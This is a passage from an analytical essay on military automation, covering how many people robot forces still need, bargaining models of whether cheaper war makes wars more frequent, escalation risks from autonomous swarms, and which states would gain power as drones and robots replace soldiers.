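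Stephen Biddle, a political scientist at Columbia University, reaches a similar conclusion from military history. In *Why new tech hasn’t revolutionized warfare in Ukraine* (2023), an opinion article for Military Times, he estimated that Ukrainian artillery, aided by drones, had caused about eight Russian casualties per hundred rounds, compared with about three in the Second World War and two in the First. Russia and Ukraine had each lost more than half of their original tanks in a year and a half, but in 1943 alone Germany lost 113 percent of the tanks it had at the start of the year. He argued that new weapons do less damage than their designers hope because the other side spreads out, takes cover and hides.

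Biddle's numbers end in August 2023, before drones became the main threat, so casualties per artillery round no longer measure the danger well. The Carnegie Endowment (2026), an American think tank, argues that the trends in Ukraine amount to a revolution in military affairs, a structural change in how wars are fought. Biddle's point about adaptation has held up better. Few soldiers remain at the front partly because both armies have spread out so far. Adaptation also takes labour. Ukraine updates its drone software every two weeks and its hardware every few weeks, according to Petraeus and Flanagan, with engineers working alongside combat units. An automated force that nobody updated would soon face an enemy that had learned its habits. To replace those engineers, AI would have to notice how the enemy had changed, devise an answer and test it.

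The British sociologist Anthony King has criticised the idea of robot armies most directly. *Robot Wars* (King, 2024) argues that scholars overestimate what autonomous swarms can do, underestimate how much swarms depend on other weapons, and wrongly assume that they favour the attacker. His book *AI, Automation, and War* (2025) concludes that AI will not replace human commanders and combatants. It draws on interviews with 123 insiders in the American, British and Israeli defence and technology sectors, according to Jacobin's *Killer Robots and the Fetish of Automation* (2026). Such interviews are good evidence of how armies have used AI so far, which is mostly to process information, but weaker evidence about machines that nobody has built.

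### Why armies may automate anyway

Petraeus and Flanagan agree that people should decide when to escalate, how to treat populations and whether a strike serves political aims. They disagree about the work below that level. Jamming is one reason to automate that work. Ukrainian crews now routinely launch drones knowing that jamming will cut the link within minutes, so the mission depends on the software that takes over.

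Speed is another reason to replace people. Petraeus and Flanagan expect platoon-sized and later battalion-sized groups of machines to coordinate without human help, within limits that a commander sets beforehand. A commander might let them attack armoured vehicles in a given corridor, for example, but require confirmation for any target within 500 metres of a hospital or school. They write that the side that waits for human approval "will lose". If so, each army has reason to remove people because its rival might, even if both would prefer to keep them. In *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), Forethought, a research organisation that studies advanced AI, also expects competition between states to drive military automation.

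The pressure is real, but Petraeus and Flanagan overstate how far it removes people. In their own example of success, Khartiia's robotised attack of late 2024, people controlled the machines remotely and coordinated them over shared video, and infantry then took the ground. Coordinated autonomous formations are still a forecast. Rivalry also doesn't guarantee quick deployment. By Petraeus and Flanagan's account, the American Replicator programme delivered only hundreds of the systems it had promised.

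Ukraine shows how fast production can grow when a country is desperate. Its output rose from about 5,000 drones in 2022 to 4.5 million first-person-view drones in 2025, according to the Australian Army Research Centre, which thought output could double again in 2026 with enough foreign funding. Petraeus and Flanagan give a lower figure for 2025, about 3.5 million. Kasapoglu, writing for the Hudson Institute, another American think tank, says drones let small formations achieve far more than their numbers would suggest. But if each drone sortie still takes several people, a country can run short of crews before it runs short of drones, which is one more reason to automate steering.

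Humanoid robots would matter most for jobs that wheeled and tracked robots cannot do, since humanoids could in principle use stairs, doors, tools and vehicles made for people. Forethought cites a rough estimate by Todd (2025) that a humanoid robot costs about $18 an hour, including its purchase price spread over its working life, and a forecast that large-scale production could bring this below $1. Forethought also says that robots would need significant technical progress to match people at all tasks.

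The estimate also fits a warehouse better than a battlefield. The purchase price of a $20,000 robot comes to $1 per hour if it works for 20,000 hours, but $200 per hour if a drone destroys it after 100. Robots could therefore become much cheaper than soldiers in guard duty, workshops and depots well before they were cheap in an assault. This could matter a good deal, because workshops and depots employ many of the people who would remain.

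Supporters of replacement also expect AI systems to keep improving at long, multi-step tasks, such as planning a supply operation or finding a fault in a robot's software. Forethought noted in 2025 that many researchers and industry leaders thought AI might plausibly surpass human experts within five or ten years. Better software would help first with planning, analysis and programming, but it would help less with physical work such as changing a broken track until robots had capable hands.

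### How many people would a thousand robots need?

The number of people that autonomy saves depends on where they work. Hinton reported that a remotely operated ground robot needs at least one operator, and that in some experiments it took three soldiers to manage one robot. RUSI warned in its summary of his paper that armies might need more soldiers to manage such robots. But Watling thought two people could oversee the firing of a whole anti-tank platoon's robots. No army has published staffing figures for a large robot force, so every number in the calculation below is an assumption.

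Suppose a force has 1,000 ground robots, with 250 on missions at any moment. Each robot on a mission needs a crew of two, and three shifts cover the day, so steering takes 250 × 2 × 3 = 1,500 people. Repair takes one mechanic for every five robots, or 200 people. Loading, charging and transport take three people for every ten robots, or 300 people. In the later rows, repair starts at 250 because autonomous robots carry more sensors and software.

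| Assumed case | Steering or watching | Repair | Supply | Total per 1,000 robots | Robots that 10,000 people could run |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A crew steers each robot remotely | 1,500 | 200 | 300 | 2,000 | 5,000 |
| Each crew of two watches ten robots | 150 | 250 | 300 | 700 | 14,300 |
| Nobody watches | 0 | 250 | 300 | 550 | 18,200 |
| Nobody watches, and machines do half the repair and supply | 0 | 125 | 150 | 275 | 36,400 |

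Most of the reduction in personnel comes from letting one crew watch several robots. Removing the crew saves only another 150 people. An army could therefore keep someone able to stop each attack without needing many more people, and the strongest reason to give up that control would be the need to act faster or a lost connection to the robots.

The result depends heavily on what share of the robots is out at once. In October, Ukraine's robots completed about a thousand missions a day from a fleet of several thousand, and many missions last only hours, so a quarter is probably too high an estimate for supply work. With a tenth out, steering would take 600 of the 1,100 people, and autonomy could remove little more than half of the total.

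Robots save labour only if each one replaces more soldiers and support staff than the number of people it needs. That number is two under the first assumption and 0.7 under the second. Neither figure includes guards, analysts, electronic-warfare specialists or factory workers. In 2022 Watling accompanied a Ukrainian team flying an autonomous drone. Eight people drove into no-man's-land to set up its communications and protect its operator, and others planned the flight and interpreted the pictures.

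### The last job sets the limit

If each robot needs a fixed amount of repair and supply work, the number of robots a force can run equals its people divided by the people each robot needs. Automating steering raises that number a great deal at first. Once no one has to steer, a better autopilot adds nothing, because every additional robot still needs mechanics and loaders. Halving the work of those mechanics and loaders doubles the force, as the last two rows show. Even if machines did 99 percent of the original work, the last 1 percent would limit how many robots a given number of people could run. If machines did that too, the limit would depend only on money, materials and factories.

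The same applies to a mission. Artillery, drones and robots may do nearly all the work of taking a town, but if infantry have to search the houses, the number of infantry limits how many towns the army can take. The infantry then become more valuable, because a shortage of them holds up everything else. Machines can therefore substitute for people in one job, such as carrying ammunition, and still complement them in the operation as a whole.

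Armies can sometimes escape the limit by dropping the job. They can destroy a town instead of searching it, throw away a broken robot instead of repairing it, or keep the enemy out of an area without occupying it. A limit can also be too loose to matter. In the last row of the table, 10,000 people run more than 36,000 robots, which might be enough for many purposes. A state could therefore need far fewer people without fully automating its military. How many it needs depends on whether it wants to destroy, defend or govern.

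### What evidence would settle the question?

Staffing across a brigade, including workshops and drone crews, would be better evidence than mission totals. The case for replacement would be stronger if several ordinary Ukrainian brigades held the same length of front with fewer people overall while the enemy attacked as hard as before. It would be weaker if the number of front-line infantry dropped but the number of crew members and technicians rose by as much.

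The most useful measure of progress in steering is how many robots one crew can run under heavy jamming and on unmapped routes. A lasting wartime rise from one robot per crew to ten would support Petraeus and Flanagan. If crews went back to one robot each whenever the enemy changed tactics, that would support Biddle's account of adaptation.

A robot unit that cleared a defended building, secured the prisoners and held the place for weeks without human visits would answer much of Tollast and Kirichenko's argument about ground. One success on a prepared route would be weak evidence. If Ukraine received enough infantry and still kept only 12 fighters in a sector, that would also suggest its commanders believed machines could do the rest.

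Peacetime armies offer a slower test. The United States will need people for its new robotics career fields, so growth in those posts over the next few years would fit either view. If support units shrank after the robots had been in service for several years, and the number of contractors did not grow to match, King and Watling would find that harder to explain.

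## Would states go to war more often if fewer of their soldiers died?

Robots can take many soldiers out of the line of fire even if they still need mechanics and loaders. A government that expects fewer of its soldiers to die has less reason to avoid war, which could make wars more frequent. War has always hurt both sides, though, and governments settle most of their disputes without it, so the effect of fewer deaths depends on why they sometimes fail to settle.

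In *Rationalist Explanations for War*, the American political scientist James Fearon (1995) argued that the real puzzle is why states fail to reach a settlement before fighting. War destroys things that both sides value, so both would be better off agreeing beforehand to roughly the division that war would produce and keeping what the fighting would have destroyed.

Suppose countries A and B dispute a province worth 1 to each of them. The winner of a war would take all of it, A has a 0.6 chance of winning, and each side would suffer losses worth 0.1 from fighting. A expects 0.6 − 0.1 = 0.5 from war, and B expects 0.4 − 0.1 = 0.3. Both therefore prefer any deal that gives A more than 0.5 and B more than 0.3, so A's share can be anywhere between 0.5 and 0.7. If each side's losses are only 0.02, A's share has to be between 0.58 and 0.62. The width of the range always equals the two sides' combined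 losses.

A deal is still possible when war costs less, but there is less room for mistakes. One source of mistakes is private information. Each government knows things about its own forces and determination that the other doesn't, and it may exaggerate both to get better terms. Suppose A knows that its chance of winning is 0.6, while B hasn't heard about A's new targeting software and puts A's chance at 0.5. If war would cost each side 0.1, B would concede up to 0.6 and A would settle for 0.5, so they can still agree. If it would cost each side 0.02, B would concede at most 0.52 and A would want at least 0.58, so they can't agree. Automated forces could make such disagreements more common, because much of their strength lies in software that outsiders can't inspect.

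### When power is about to shift

No court can enforce an agreement between two states, so a deal also has to last when their relative strength changes. Suppose both know that A's chance of winning will soon fall from 0.6 to 0.5, perhaps because B is building robot factories. Assume that they divide the province once, that neither can pay the other to accept, and that a war now would settle the matter for good. Assume also that B will reopen the deal later if it would then gain by fighting. The table gives the shares of the province for A that both sides would prefer to war.

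| Cost of war to each side | Before the shift | After the shift | Both before and after |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.5 to 0.7 | 0.4 to 0.6 | 0.5 to 0.6 |
| 0.02 | 0.58 to 0.62 | 0.48 to 0.52 | None |

With costs of 0.1, the two could agree that A keeps 0.55 and B gets 0.45. B would still accept this deal after growing stronger, because it would expect only 0.4 from a war. With costs of 0.02, a stronger B would expect 0.48 from war and would not let A keep more than 0.52. A can foresee this and expects 0.58 from fighting now, so it attacks while it is ahead. Fearon attributes such preventive wars to B's inability to commit to a deal, rather than to its growth alone. Higher costs can make up for that inability by leaving B with no reason to break the deal.

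The result depends on the assumptions. B could still buy peace by making an irreversible payment worth at least 0.06 at the start, and Fearon thinks states can usually find some form of side payment. The cost figures are also invented. Soldiers' deaths are only one cost of war, along with ruined cities, lost trade and spending on weapons. Machines may not reduce those deaths if both sides have machines, as Russell warned.

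### What robot battles would leave unsettled

In *Blood and robots* (2019), the political scientist Erik Gartzke applies the bargaining account to wars fought by machines. He concedes that nobody has ever fought a war without human combatants, so he argues from theory and partial parallels.

He expects conflict to become more frequent when governments risk fewer lives, because they will need less public support to fight. Rivals might skirmish almost continuously with drones, missiles and cyberattacks, and occasionally a skirmish would grow. But he also argues that a state with no hope against a robot army will often concede or avoid a fight, so automation may move conflicts to new places more than it multiplies them. American drone strikes in Pakistan and Yemen are consistent with both possibilities, because the United States used force in places where it might not have sent troops, but they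 can't show whether the total number of conflicts rose.

He also expects wars to become less decisive. Fighting normally ends when both sides agree on how the rest of the war would go, and to agree they have to learn who is stronger and who is willing to suffer more. A battle between robots shows whose robots are better but reveals little about resolve, the willingness to bear losses, unless the machines are expensive compared with what is at stake. The loser can build new ones and refuse to give way. Gartzke points to the Gulf War of 1991, when bombing wrecked Saddam Hussein's palaces but didn't make him leave Kuwait.

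This argument works best when the winner needs the loser's consent, for example to change a policy. A winner that wants territory can take it once the defending robots are gone. American-led ground forces did drive Iraq out of Kuwait. Machines might also be too valuable to treat as disposable. Gartzke himself notes that in the First World War the British and German governments hesitated to risk their fleets in a decisive battle.

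A winner needs ground forces to hold the territory it takes, and Gartzke thinks automation would make those forces important again. Occupation takes a great deal of labour, and he names its cost as one reason European colonial rule ended and interest in conquest faded. Cheap robots that patrolled streets could make occupation affordable again. This is the weakest step in the argument on present evidence, because machines still can't search houses or win the trust of informants. Gartzke also expects military strength to come increasingly from factories rather than from people and farmland, which would remove one motive for conquest even as conquest became cheaper.

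Gartzke's bleakest prediction is that states and armed groups would have more reason to attack civilians. After the Somali warlord Mohamed Farrah Aidid's fighters killed 18 Americans in Mogadishu, President Clinton was persuaded to withdraw. If the Americans had sent only robots, the fighters could have destroyed machines, which America would have replaced, or looked for people to kill elsewhere. Two robot armies would face a similar problem, because the side that won the battle might still have to threaten people before the other gave in. Gartzke's precedent is the Second World War, when Britain and the United States invested in bombers partly to avoid another slaughter in the trenches, found that they could seldom hit precise targets, and turned to bombing cities.

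The prediction that states would attack civilians if robots replaced soldiers assumes that there would be nobody else to attack. An army with thousands of robots would still have drone crews, workshops and supply troops, so the temptation to attack civilians would probably grow only gradually as those people disappeared. The prediction also assumes that killing civilians makes governments concede. Gartzke credits the atomic bombs with Japan's surrender, but the Soviet Union entered the war against Japan between the two bombings, and historians still dispute which mattered more. States also attack civilians when there are soldiers to fight, as Russia has done by bombing Ukrainian cities while facing a very large Ukrainian army.

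### Cheap threats

Gartzke thinks a state that sends robots may look half-hearted. Sterbenz and Trager (2019), in *Autonomous Weapons and Coercive Threats*, reach nearly the opposite conclusion about a strong state threatening a weak one. A government is willing to fight when its chance of winning multiplied by the value of the prize exceeds its losses from fighting. Suppose it has a 0.9 chance of winning something it values at 10, which gives 9. If it would lose 12 by fighting, its threat is a bluff. If autonomous weapons cut those losses to 3, the same threat is genuine. Sterbenz and Trager therefore expect strong states to make more threats over minor issues that they used to leave alone.

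The weak state also has to decide whether to believe the threat. Governments have traditionally shown that they were serious by accepting a burden or risk, such as mobilising an army or stationing a small "tripwire" force abroad whose deaths would pull them into a war. Sterbenz and Trager argue that a state has less to prove when it would lose little by carrying out its threat. Massing drones on a border might be enough to make the threat believable.

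The two views are compatible if they apply to different threats. Robots on the border are convincing evidence that a state will launch a strike that risks few of its soldiers, but not that it will endure a long war. A target that could survive the strike might still refuse to give in, as Gartzke expects.

Sterbenz and Trager also see a danger for the strong state. Private demands are persuasive partly because a government takes a risk by making them. A state that can win easily risks little, so its demands may be less persuasive, and it may rely instead on its reputation for carrying out threats. Its opponent also has a reputation to protect, so the two may end up fighting over something neither values much.

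They expect much less change between states that can do each other serious damage. If an enemy can still hit a country's cities, especially with nuclear weapons, removing soldiers from the front leaves most of the cost of war in place. In the example of the province, the costs would stay closer to 0.1 than to 0.02. Such states would still need to risk lives to show resolve, and willingness to do so might become more impressive as it became rarer.

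Cheaper force can also help prevent a war if it makes a promise to defend another country more believable. RAND's *Do Robots Lure Us to War?* (2026), a doctoral dissertation submitted in August 2023, modelled a confrontation between major powers over a third country. In the model, autonomous weapons could raise the risk of war by improving an attacker's chances of success, lowering the economic cost of war or increasing the political benefits of fighting, though none of these effects was certain. The dissertation recommends that the United States improve its own chances of winning and make mobilisation cheaper, to make its commitment to defend the third country more credible. Lower costs could therefore encourage or deter an attacker, depending on which side gained more from them.

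### Crises at machine speed

In all these arguments somebody chooses to fight, but Altmann and Sauer (2017), in *Autonomous Weapon Systems and Strategic Stability*, worry that nobody would have time to choose. Jürgen Altmann is a physicist who studies arms control, and Frank Sauer is the political scientist who called Phalanx a precursor to autonomous weapons. They imagine two hostile swarms deployed close together in a crisis. Each swarm's software has a fraction of a second to decide whether the other is attacking, because a side that waited to be certain might lose its whole swarm. The software could mistake sunlight for a rocket flame and counterattack, and the other side's software would then respond to a real attack.

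Programs already interact in ways that nobody intended. In 2011 the pricing software of two Amazon sellers raised the price of an out-of-print biology textbook to $23.7 million. In the "flash crash" of May 2010, automated trading helped drive down share prices in New York until circuit breakers suspended trading. Altmann and Sauer point out that no authority could halt two armies in this way. During the Cold War, American and Soviet officers received several false warnings of nuclear attack, and they had time to check them because a missile took 10 to 30 minutes to arrive.

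Governments could write limits into their own software, such as a rule that a swarm may dodge but not return fire without permission. They would be tempted to remove such limits so that their swarms could react faster. A clash between swarms would not commit either government to a wider war, and leaders could stop after losing a few hundred drones. The risk of escalation would be greater if the swarms threatened command centres or nuclear forces. In a RAND wargame, the speed of autonomous systems led to escalation that the players had not intended. Players also signalled resolve by changing how much autonomy they gave their machines. Governments could do the same to show commitment without risking soldiers, but the signal would work by making accidents more likely.

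Altmann and Sauer also see a reason for deliberate attacks, since swarms would be cheap, spare soldiers and be hard to stop, which would reward whoever struck first. The province example shows why this advantage is more dangerous when war costs less. Suppose striking first adds 0.05 to either side's chance of winning, so that A's chance is 0.65 if it attacks first and 0.55 if B does. If war costs each side 0.1, A would accept a share of 0.55 and B would concede up to 0.65. If war costs each side 0.02, A would want at least 0.63 and B would concede at most 0.57, so no split would satisfy both and each would have reason to attack first.

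### Do people support wars more when machines fight them?

Fearon treated each state as a single decision-maker that suffers the harm from its own wars. He set aside leaders who enjoy the benefits of war while soldiers and citizens suffer the harm, although he thought such cases very important in practice. Simmons-Edler, Badman and colleagues (2024) address these cases in *AI-Powered Autonomous Weapons Risk Geopolitical Instability and Threaten AI Research*. They argue that the political damage from soldiers' deaths restrains governments, and that autonomous weapons would reduce it. A strong state could attack a weak one with less opposition at home, while equal powers could drift into small conflicts that might spread. With fewer soldiers present, there would also be fewer witnesses to report failures and war crimes.

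They assume, generously, that autonomous weapons would kill no more civilians than soldiers do. Even then, they write, better weapons would make the problem worse, because a rise in the number of wars could outweigh the fall in deaths per war. If deaths per war fell by half and wars became three times as common, total deaths would rise by half. They want armies to keep a significant number of people on the battlefield beside their machines. That would preserve the restraint on going to war, but governments would have to expose soldiers to avoidable danger, and few are likely to accept this unless their rivals do.

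Opinion studies give the argument some support. *Wargame of Drones* (Lin-Greenberg, 2022) reviews research that found American presidents, national security officials and the public more willing to support sending drones than crewed aircraft. It also cites work that found the public cared more about a war's goal and chance of success than about casualties. Both findings can be true, because removing pilots might win over people who already think a mission worthwhile without making an unpopular war popular. Approving a drone flight is also a much smaller decision than approving a war.

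There is less evidence from outside the United States. The RAND dissertation found that robotic technology had no significant effect on Russian public support for a proposed military intervention, while moral arguments had the most influence. An effect could have been too small to detect, and Russians may be guarded with researchers about military matters. Still, the result fits the plausible idea that automation makes the least difference where the government already tolerates heavy losses. Altmann and Sauer likewise expect the fall in political risk to matter especially in democracies.

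### Losing a machine instead of a person

Leaders are readier to send machines into combat because they mind losing them less, and for the same reason they can be slower to retaliate when one is destroyed. Turkey shot down a Russian drone in October 2015, and Russia publicly ignored it. A month later Turkey shot down a Russian jet with a crew, and Russia bombed Turkish-backed rebels and supply convoys in Syria. On 20 June 2019 Iran shot down an American Global Hawk, a surveillance drone that cost about $130 million. President Trump said it would have made "a big, big difference" if anyone had been on board. He prepared a strike on Iran but called it off, saying that killing about 150 people would be out of proportion to the loss of an unmanned drone. The World (2022), an American news programme, reported that the absence of a crew kept the shootdown from starting a broader war.

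Erik Lin-Greenberg, a political scientist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, tested this explanation with wargames. He asked groups of national security professionals to plan a response to an enemy shooting down an American military aircraft, and varied at random only whether the aircraft had a crew. He repeated the game several times with different people and checked the results with a survey experiment on military officers. *Wargame of Drones* proposes that leaders show restraint after losing a machine because they see less need to weaken an enemy or protect their reputation, and because they feel less anger.

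No team that lost a drone proposed a retaliatory strike, and every team that lost a crewed aircraft did, according to Boston University's *The Remote Revolution*, an account of a talk Lin-Greenberg gave there. The Turkish case alone can't show that the crew caused the difference, because the two shootdowns also differed in timing and circumstances. The games randomly varied whether the aircraft had a crew, which makes that explanation likely. But there were only a few games, and the players knew that nobody would die as a result of their plans.

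The finding covers the response to losing one remotely operated aircraft in a crisis. A state that lost hundreds of drones, or a fleet it needed for its defence, might respond much more strongly. Enemies might also shoot down more drones once they learned that doing so brought little retaliation. CNA, an American research organisation, concludes in *Impact of Unmanned Systems to Escalation Dynamics* that uncrewed systems can make people either more or less careful about escalation.

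Lin-Greenberg expects more frequent conflict at a generally lower intensity. Whether that means more wars depends on how much drones increase the number of confrontations and how much they reduce the share that become wars, and nobody has measured either well. For example, if crewed aircraft produced 100 confrontations and 10 percent became wars, there would be 10 wars. If drones tripled the number of confrontations and cut that share to 3 percent, there would be 9 wars. If they cut it only to 5 percent, there would be 15.

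States also find restraint easiest when only machines are lost. A drone that kills soldiers or civilians gives the other side deaths to avenge, just as a piloted aircraft would. Drones might therefore calm a crisis limited to surveillance flights and shootdowns, but do much less to calm one in which they are dropping bombs.

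## Which states would gain power if numbers of soldiers mattered less?

In the example of the disputed province, country A had a fixed 0.6 chance of winning, but in a real dispute that chance depends on each side's strength. People strengthen a state by serving in its forces and by working in the economy that pays for them. Wealth buys weapons, at home or from abroad. Industry replaces weapons destroyed in the fighting, which in a long war can matter more than the initial stock. Technology and training affect how much each soldier and weapon achieves. If machines did more of the fighting, a state with many potential recruits would lose some of its advantage, but it isn't obvious which states would gain. Writers have predicted gains for small rich states, ageing states, the countries with the most factories and the leaders in AI, and some of these predictions conflict.

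### Two states with equal capital

Economists often model output as capital and labour multiplied together, with an exponent on each to show how much it counts. The same formula gives a rough model of military strength:

strength = K^w × L^(1 − w)

K is capital (weapons, robots and the factories that replace them), L is the number of people available, and w is the weight of capital, between 0 and 1. When w is 0.5, capital and people count equally. When w is 0.9, doubling capital raises strength by 87 percent, while doubling the number of people raises it by only 7 percent.

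Suppose two states have the same capital and one has four times as many people. If capital and labour count equally, the larger state is 4^0.5 = 2 times as strong. If automation raises the weight of capital to 0.9, the larger state is 4^0.1, or about 1.15 times as strong. The table also includes a case in which the smaller state has twice its rival's capital.

| Weight of capital | Equal capital | Smaller state has twice the capital | Capital the smaller state needs to draw level |
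|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | Larger state 2.00 times as strong | Larger state 1.41 times as strong | 4.00 times its rival's |
| 0.7 | Larger state 1.52 times as strong | Smaller state 1.07 times as strong | 1.81 times its rival's |
| 0.9 | Larger state 1.15 times as strong | Smaller state 1.62 times as strong | 1.17 times its rival's |

A country with more people usually has more capital too. If the two states had the same capital per person, the larger would have four times as much of both, and it would be four times as strong at any weight, because 4^w × 4^(1 − w) is always 4. Automation therefore narrows the gap only if the small state has more capital per person than its rival. It makes total wealth matter more and population less, but the two largest economies, the United States and China, also have very large populations.

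The weights are invented, and nobody has measured the real weight. The formula also assumes that enough capital can always make up for missing people, but a state without enough crews, mechanics and loaders would gain nothing from buying more robots. The model leaves out skill, geography, allies and willingness to fight, and treats attack and defence alike.

### Small, rich and ageing states

In a 2018 article for the U.S. Naval Institute, John Allen, a retired American general, and Amir Husain, the founder of the AI company SparkCognition, argued that small rich states could gain military power. They expected the number of able-bodied people in a country to stop being a reliable guide to its military potential. They imagined barely crewed fleets, with ships the size of helicopter carriers launching autonomous aircraft, and robotic factories building the machines. A country would need money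 to attract skilled people, acquire technology developed elsewhere and invest in equipment. Their examples were Qatar and the United Arab Emirates (UAE), which had used force as far away as Libya with contracted fighters and a few advanced weapons.

Allen sat on SparkCognition's board, so both men had an interest in armies buying AI. The UAE example is also weaker than it looks, because the UAE used its money to hire fighters as well as to replace them. A state that buys its machines abroad depends on the seller for spare parts and software updates, and in a long war for replacements. China had been converting fighter jets designed in the 1950s and 1960s into drones, and Allen and Husain expected countries with large, ageing forces to be able to modernise them cheaply this way. That would favour big states, since a small state has few old jets to convert. Allen and Husain also set aside nuclear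 weapons, which already let small states such as Israel and North Korea hold off stronger opponents.

Ageing states might gain power if they needed fewer young soldiers and workers. Hans Morgenthau, a leading twentieth-century theorist of international relations, thought that a nation with most of its people between 20 and 40 would do better than an older one, even a larger one, because that age group supplies most workers and soldiers. In *The Proliferation of Autonomous Weapons Systems*, the Israeli researcher Liran Antebi argues that autonomous weapons would weaken this link between age and power, and that automation in factories and services would weaken it further.

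In the model, a state that loses 30 percent of its potential recruits and keeps its capital becomes 16 percent weaker if capital and labour count equally, but less than 4 percent weaker if capital has a weight of 0.9. However, an ageing population also means fewer workers and taxpayers. If the state's capital also fell by 10 percent, it would lose about 12 percent of its strength even at the higher weight. Automated weapons would therefore ease a shortage of soldiers more than they would ease the economic effects of ageing. Reducing those effects would require automation outside the armed forces.

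Governments that struggle to find enough soldiers already have reason to buy machines. Michael Horowitz (2018) pointed out in *Artificial Intelligence, International Competition, and the Balance of Power* that Australia, Canada and many European countries have plenty of capital, high wages and trouble finding recruits. South Korea, which relies on conscripts and has one of the world's lowest birth rates, developed a semi-autonomous gun, the SGR-A1, to guard its border with the North. Japan, another ageing country, has signed a contract to buy drones from the Ukrainian company SkyFall, according to UA.NEWS's *The Ukrainian Ministry of Defense has increased its drone purchases by 300%* (2026). These examples show that such states want machines, but not that machines have let any of them manage with fewer soldiers.

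China and Russia are ageing too, so small democracies would not be the only states to benefit. Populous, young and poor states would lose most, because they would have many recruits but little capital. Antebi expects this to widen the gap between developed and poorer countries. Numbers and courage once made up for some of a poor army's disadvantages, but they would help less against machines. Antebi thinks some of the losers might turn to terrorism, or to a black market in inferior autonomous weapons.

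### How quickly would the technology spread?

Poorer countries would fall behind less if they could copy the machines cheaply. Horowitz's adoption capacity theory explains the spread of military technology by how much it costs and how far an army has to reorganise to use it. Expensive technology with only military uses, such as stealth aircraft, spreads slowly and keeps its first owners ahead. Technology that companies develop for ordinary customers spreads much faster. Railways let nineteenth-century armies move quickly, but merchants wanted them too. Many countries therefore built dense networks, which made it hard for any of them to keep a lead.

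AI could concentrate military power in a few states or spread it among many. Training an advanced algorithm takes a great deal of computing hardware, but the finished software runs on much less and is easier to copy. If armies can adapt commercial AI, Horowitz expects many countries to follow the leaders closely, and he compares the result to the rivalry over steel and chemicals in the late nineteenth century. Rival forces would then have machines of similar quality, and each would try to win by having more of them.

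In his alternative scenario, the most important military AI has no civilian counterpart. An example might be software that coordinates a whole battle at machine speed and has to withstand hacking and deception that few companies face. In that case, or if only the richest countries can afford enough computing power, power would concentrate among the leading militaries, such as those of the United States, China and Russia.

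States also differ in how well they use the same technology. Every European country had railways, rifles and the telegraph at around the same time in the mid-nineteenth century, but Prussia was the first to combine them to move and direct its armies quickly. Britain invented the aircraft carrier in 1918 but at first used carrier planes to spot targets for battleships, while the American and Japanese navies turned the carrier into a mobile airfield. The Soviet Union tried for decades to master carrier warfare and failed. Horowitz thinks the leading military power is most likely to repeat Britain's mistake, because it believes it is already ahead and its senior officers owe their status to existing weapons.

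Small drones have so far followed the commercial route. Turkey has sold its Bayraktar TB2 armed drone to more than two dozen countries, and Azerbaijan used it to help defeat Armenian forces in 2020. Russia bought Shahed attack drones from Iran in 2022 and then began making them itself. Neither Turkey nor Iran is a leader in AI. Organisation can also spread quickly. Oleksandr Syrskyi, Ukraine's commander-in-chief, said in May 2026 that Russia was copying the equipment, tactics and structure of Ukraine's drone forces, according to *Russia is rapidly ramping up production of FPV drones* (2026), a report by Censor.NET. Peacetime armies may be slower than Russia, which had a strong reason to overcome the resistance that Horowitz describes because Ukrainian drones were killing its soldiers.

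The United States, the leading military power, now buys combat drones from Ukraine. Ukraine issued its first export licence for finished combat drones on 1 July 2026, and the drones went to the US Army, according to UA.NEWS's *Ukraine could produce up to 9 million FPV drones this year* (2026).

We can infer much less from this evidence about the AI leaders' prospects, because a pilot can steer a small drone with cheap electronics. Some military AI also needs data that companies can't collect. Britain has signed a deal with Ukraine for battlefield data to help develop AI drone swarms, according to The Kyiv Independent's *Ukraine's drone production jumps 370% in 2026* (2026). Countries that have such data can share it by agreement or refuse to. Controls on chips also give chip makers some power, though Russia smuggled Nvidia computers for its Lancet drones, which suggests that a country can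 get small quantities anyway.

A lead may also stop mattering once the technology is good enough. *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities* (2023) notes that when performance in a field nears a ceiling, the leader can no longer rely on having a better system. Whether the leader can defend itself then depends on whether the technology favours attack or defence.

### Factories and parts

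If rivals have machines of similar quality, the country that can build more of them has the advantage. In 1790 China made about a third of the world's manufactured goods, and Europe and India made about a quarter each, according to the Center for a New American Security (CNAS 2021), an American think tank. By 1900 Europe's share was 62 percent, China's was 6 percent and India's was less than 2 percent. By 1914 Europeans occupied or controlled more than 80 percent of the world's land. China and India had huge populations, but these did not protect them. Europeans still relied on soldiers, however. Britain held India largely with Indian troops, which its industry and money enabled it to use.

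Drone production gives a recent test of this. In December 2025 Ukraine's defence minister expected the army to receive three million first-person-view (FPV) drones that year, nearly 2.5 times as many as in 2024, as Zadorozhnyy (2025), in *Ukraine on track to receive total of 3 million FPV drones*, reported. The estimates for 2026 are higher but far apart:

- In January a deputy defence minister told a conference that Ukraine planned to make more than seven million drones of all kinds, according to RBC-Ukraine.
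- The same month Ukraine's National Security and Defense Council said that more than 160 companies could together make over eight million FPV drones a year, as the news site LIGA reported in *Ukraine is capable of producing 8 million FPV drones per year* (2026).
- In June TechRadar's *Ukraine says allied billions could unleash the largest drone production* (2026) cited independent analysts who expected five or six million aerial and naval drones.
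- In November Yegor Firsov, a former member of parliament now serving in the army, put the year's output of FPV drones at eight to nine million in the interview reported by UA.NEWS.

Purchases give a rough check on these estimates. By October 2026 the procurement agency had contracted for 54 percent more FPV drones than in all of 2025, UA.NEWS reported. If its 2025 contracts roughly matched the 2.4 million drones it supplied that year, the 2026 contracts came to about 3.7 million. Brigades and volunteers also buy drones, and the year was not over, but this total fits the analysts' estimate better than Firsov's. The 370 percent in the Kyiv Independent's headline doesn't measure output either, because it refers to deliveries, which were almost 3.7 times those of the same period in 2025.

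The figures for Russia come from Ukraine and differ even more. Syrskyi, citing military intelligence, said Russia planned to make 7.3 million FPV drones in 2026. A French edition of the same article, TechRadar's *L'Ukraine affiche une ambition gigantesque* (2026), cites Ukrainian intelligence assessments of 1.2 to 1.8 million drones a year. The first number is a plan and the second an estimate of output, and they may cover different types. But Russia would have to at least quadruple its production for both to be right.

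TechRadar puts Chinese output at about two million drones a year, mostly civilian models for beginners, without saying who made the estimate. That would be fewer than Ukraine makes, but it is a poor guide to what China could make in a war, because China makes most of the world's small commercial drones and enormous quantities of the batteries, motors and electronics that go into them. Ukraine raised its output from 5,000 drones to millions in three years, starting from a much smaller industrial base. China's ability to convert civilian factories is the best reason to expect it to gain from a contest of numbers, though nobody has tested that ability in a war.

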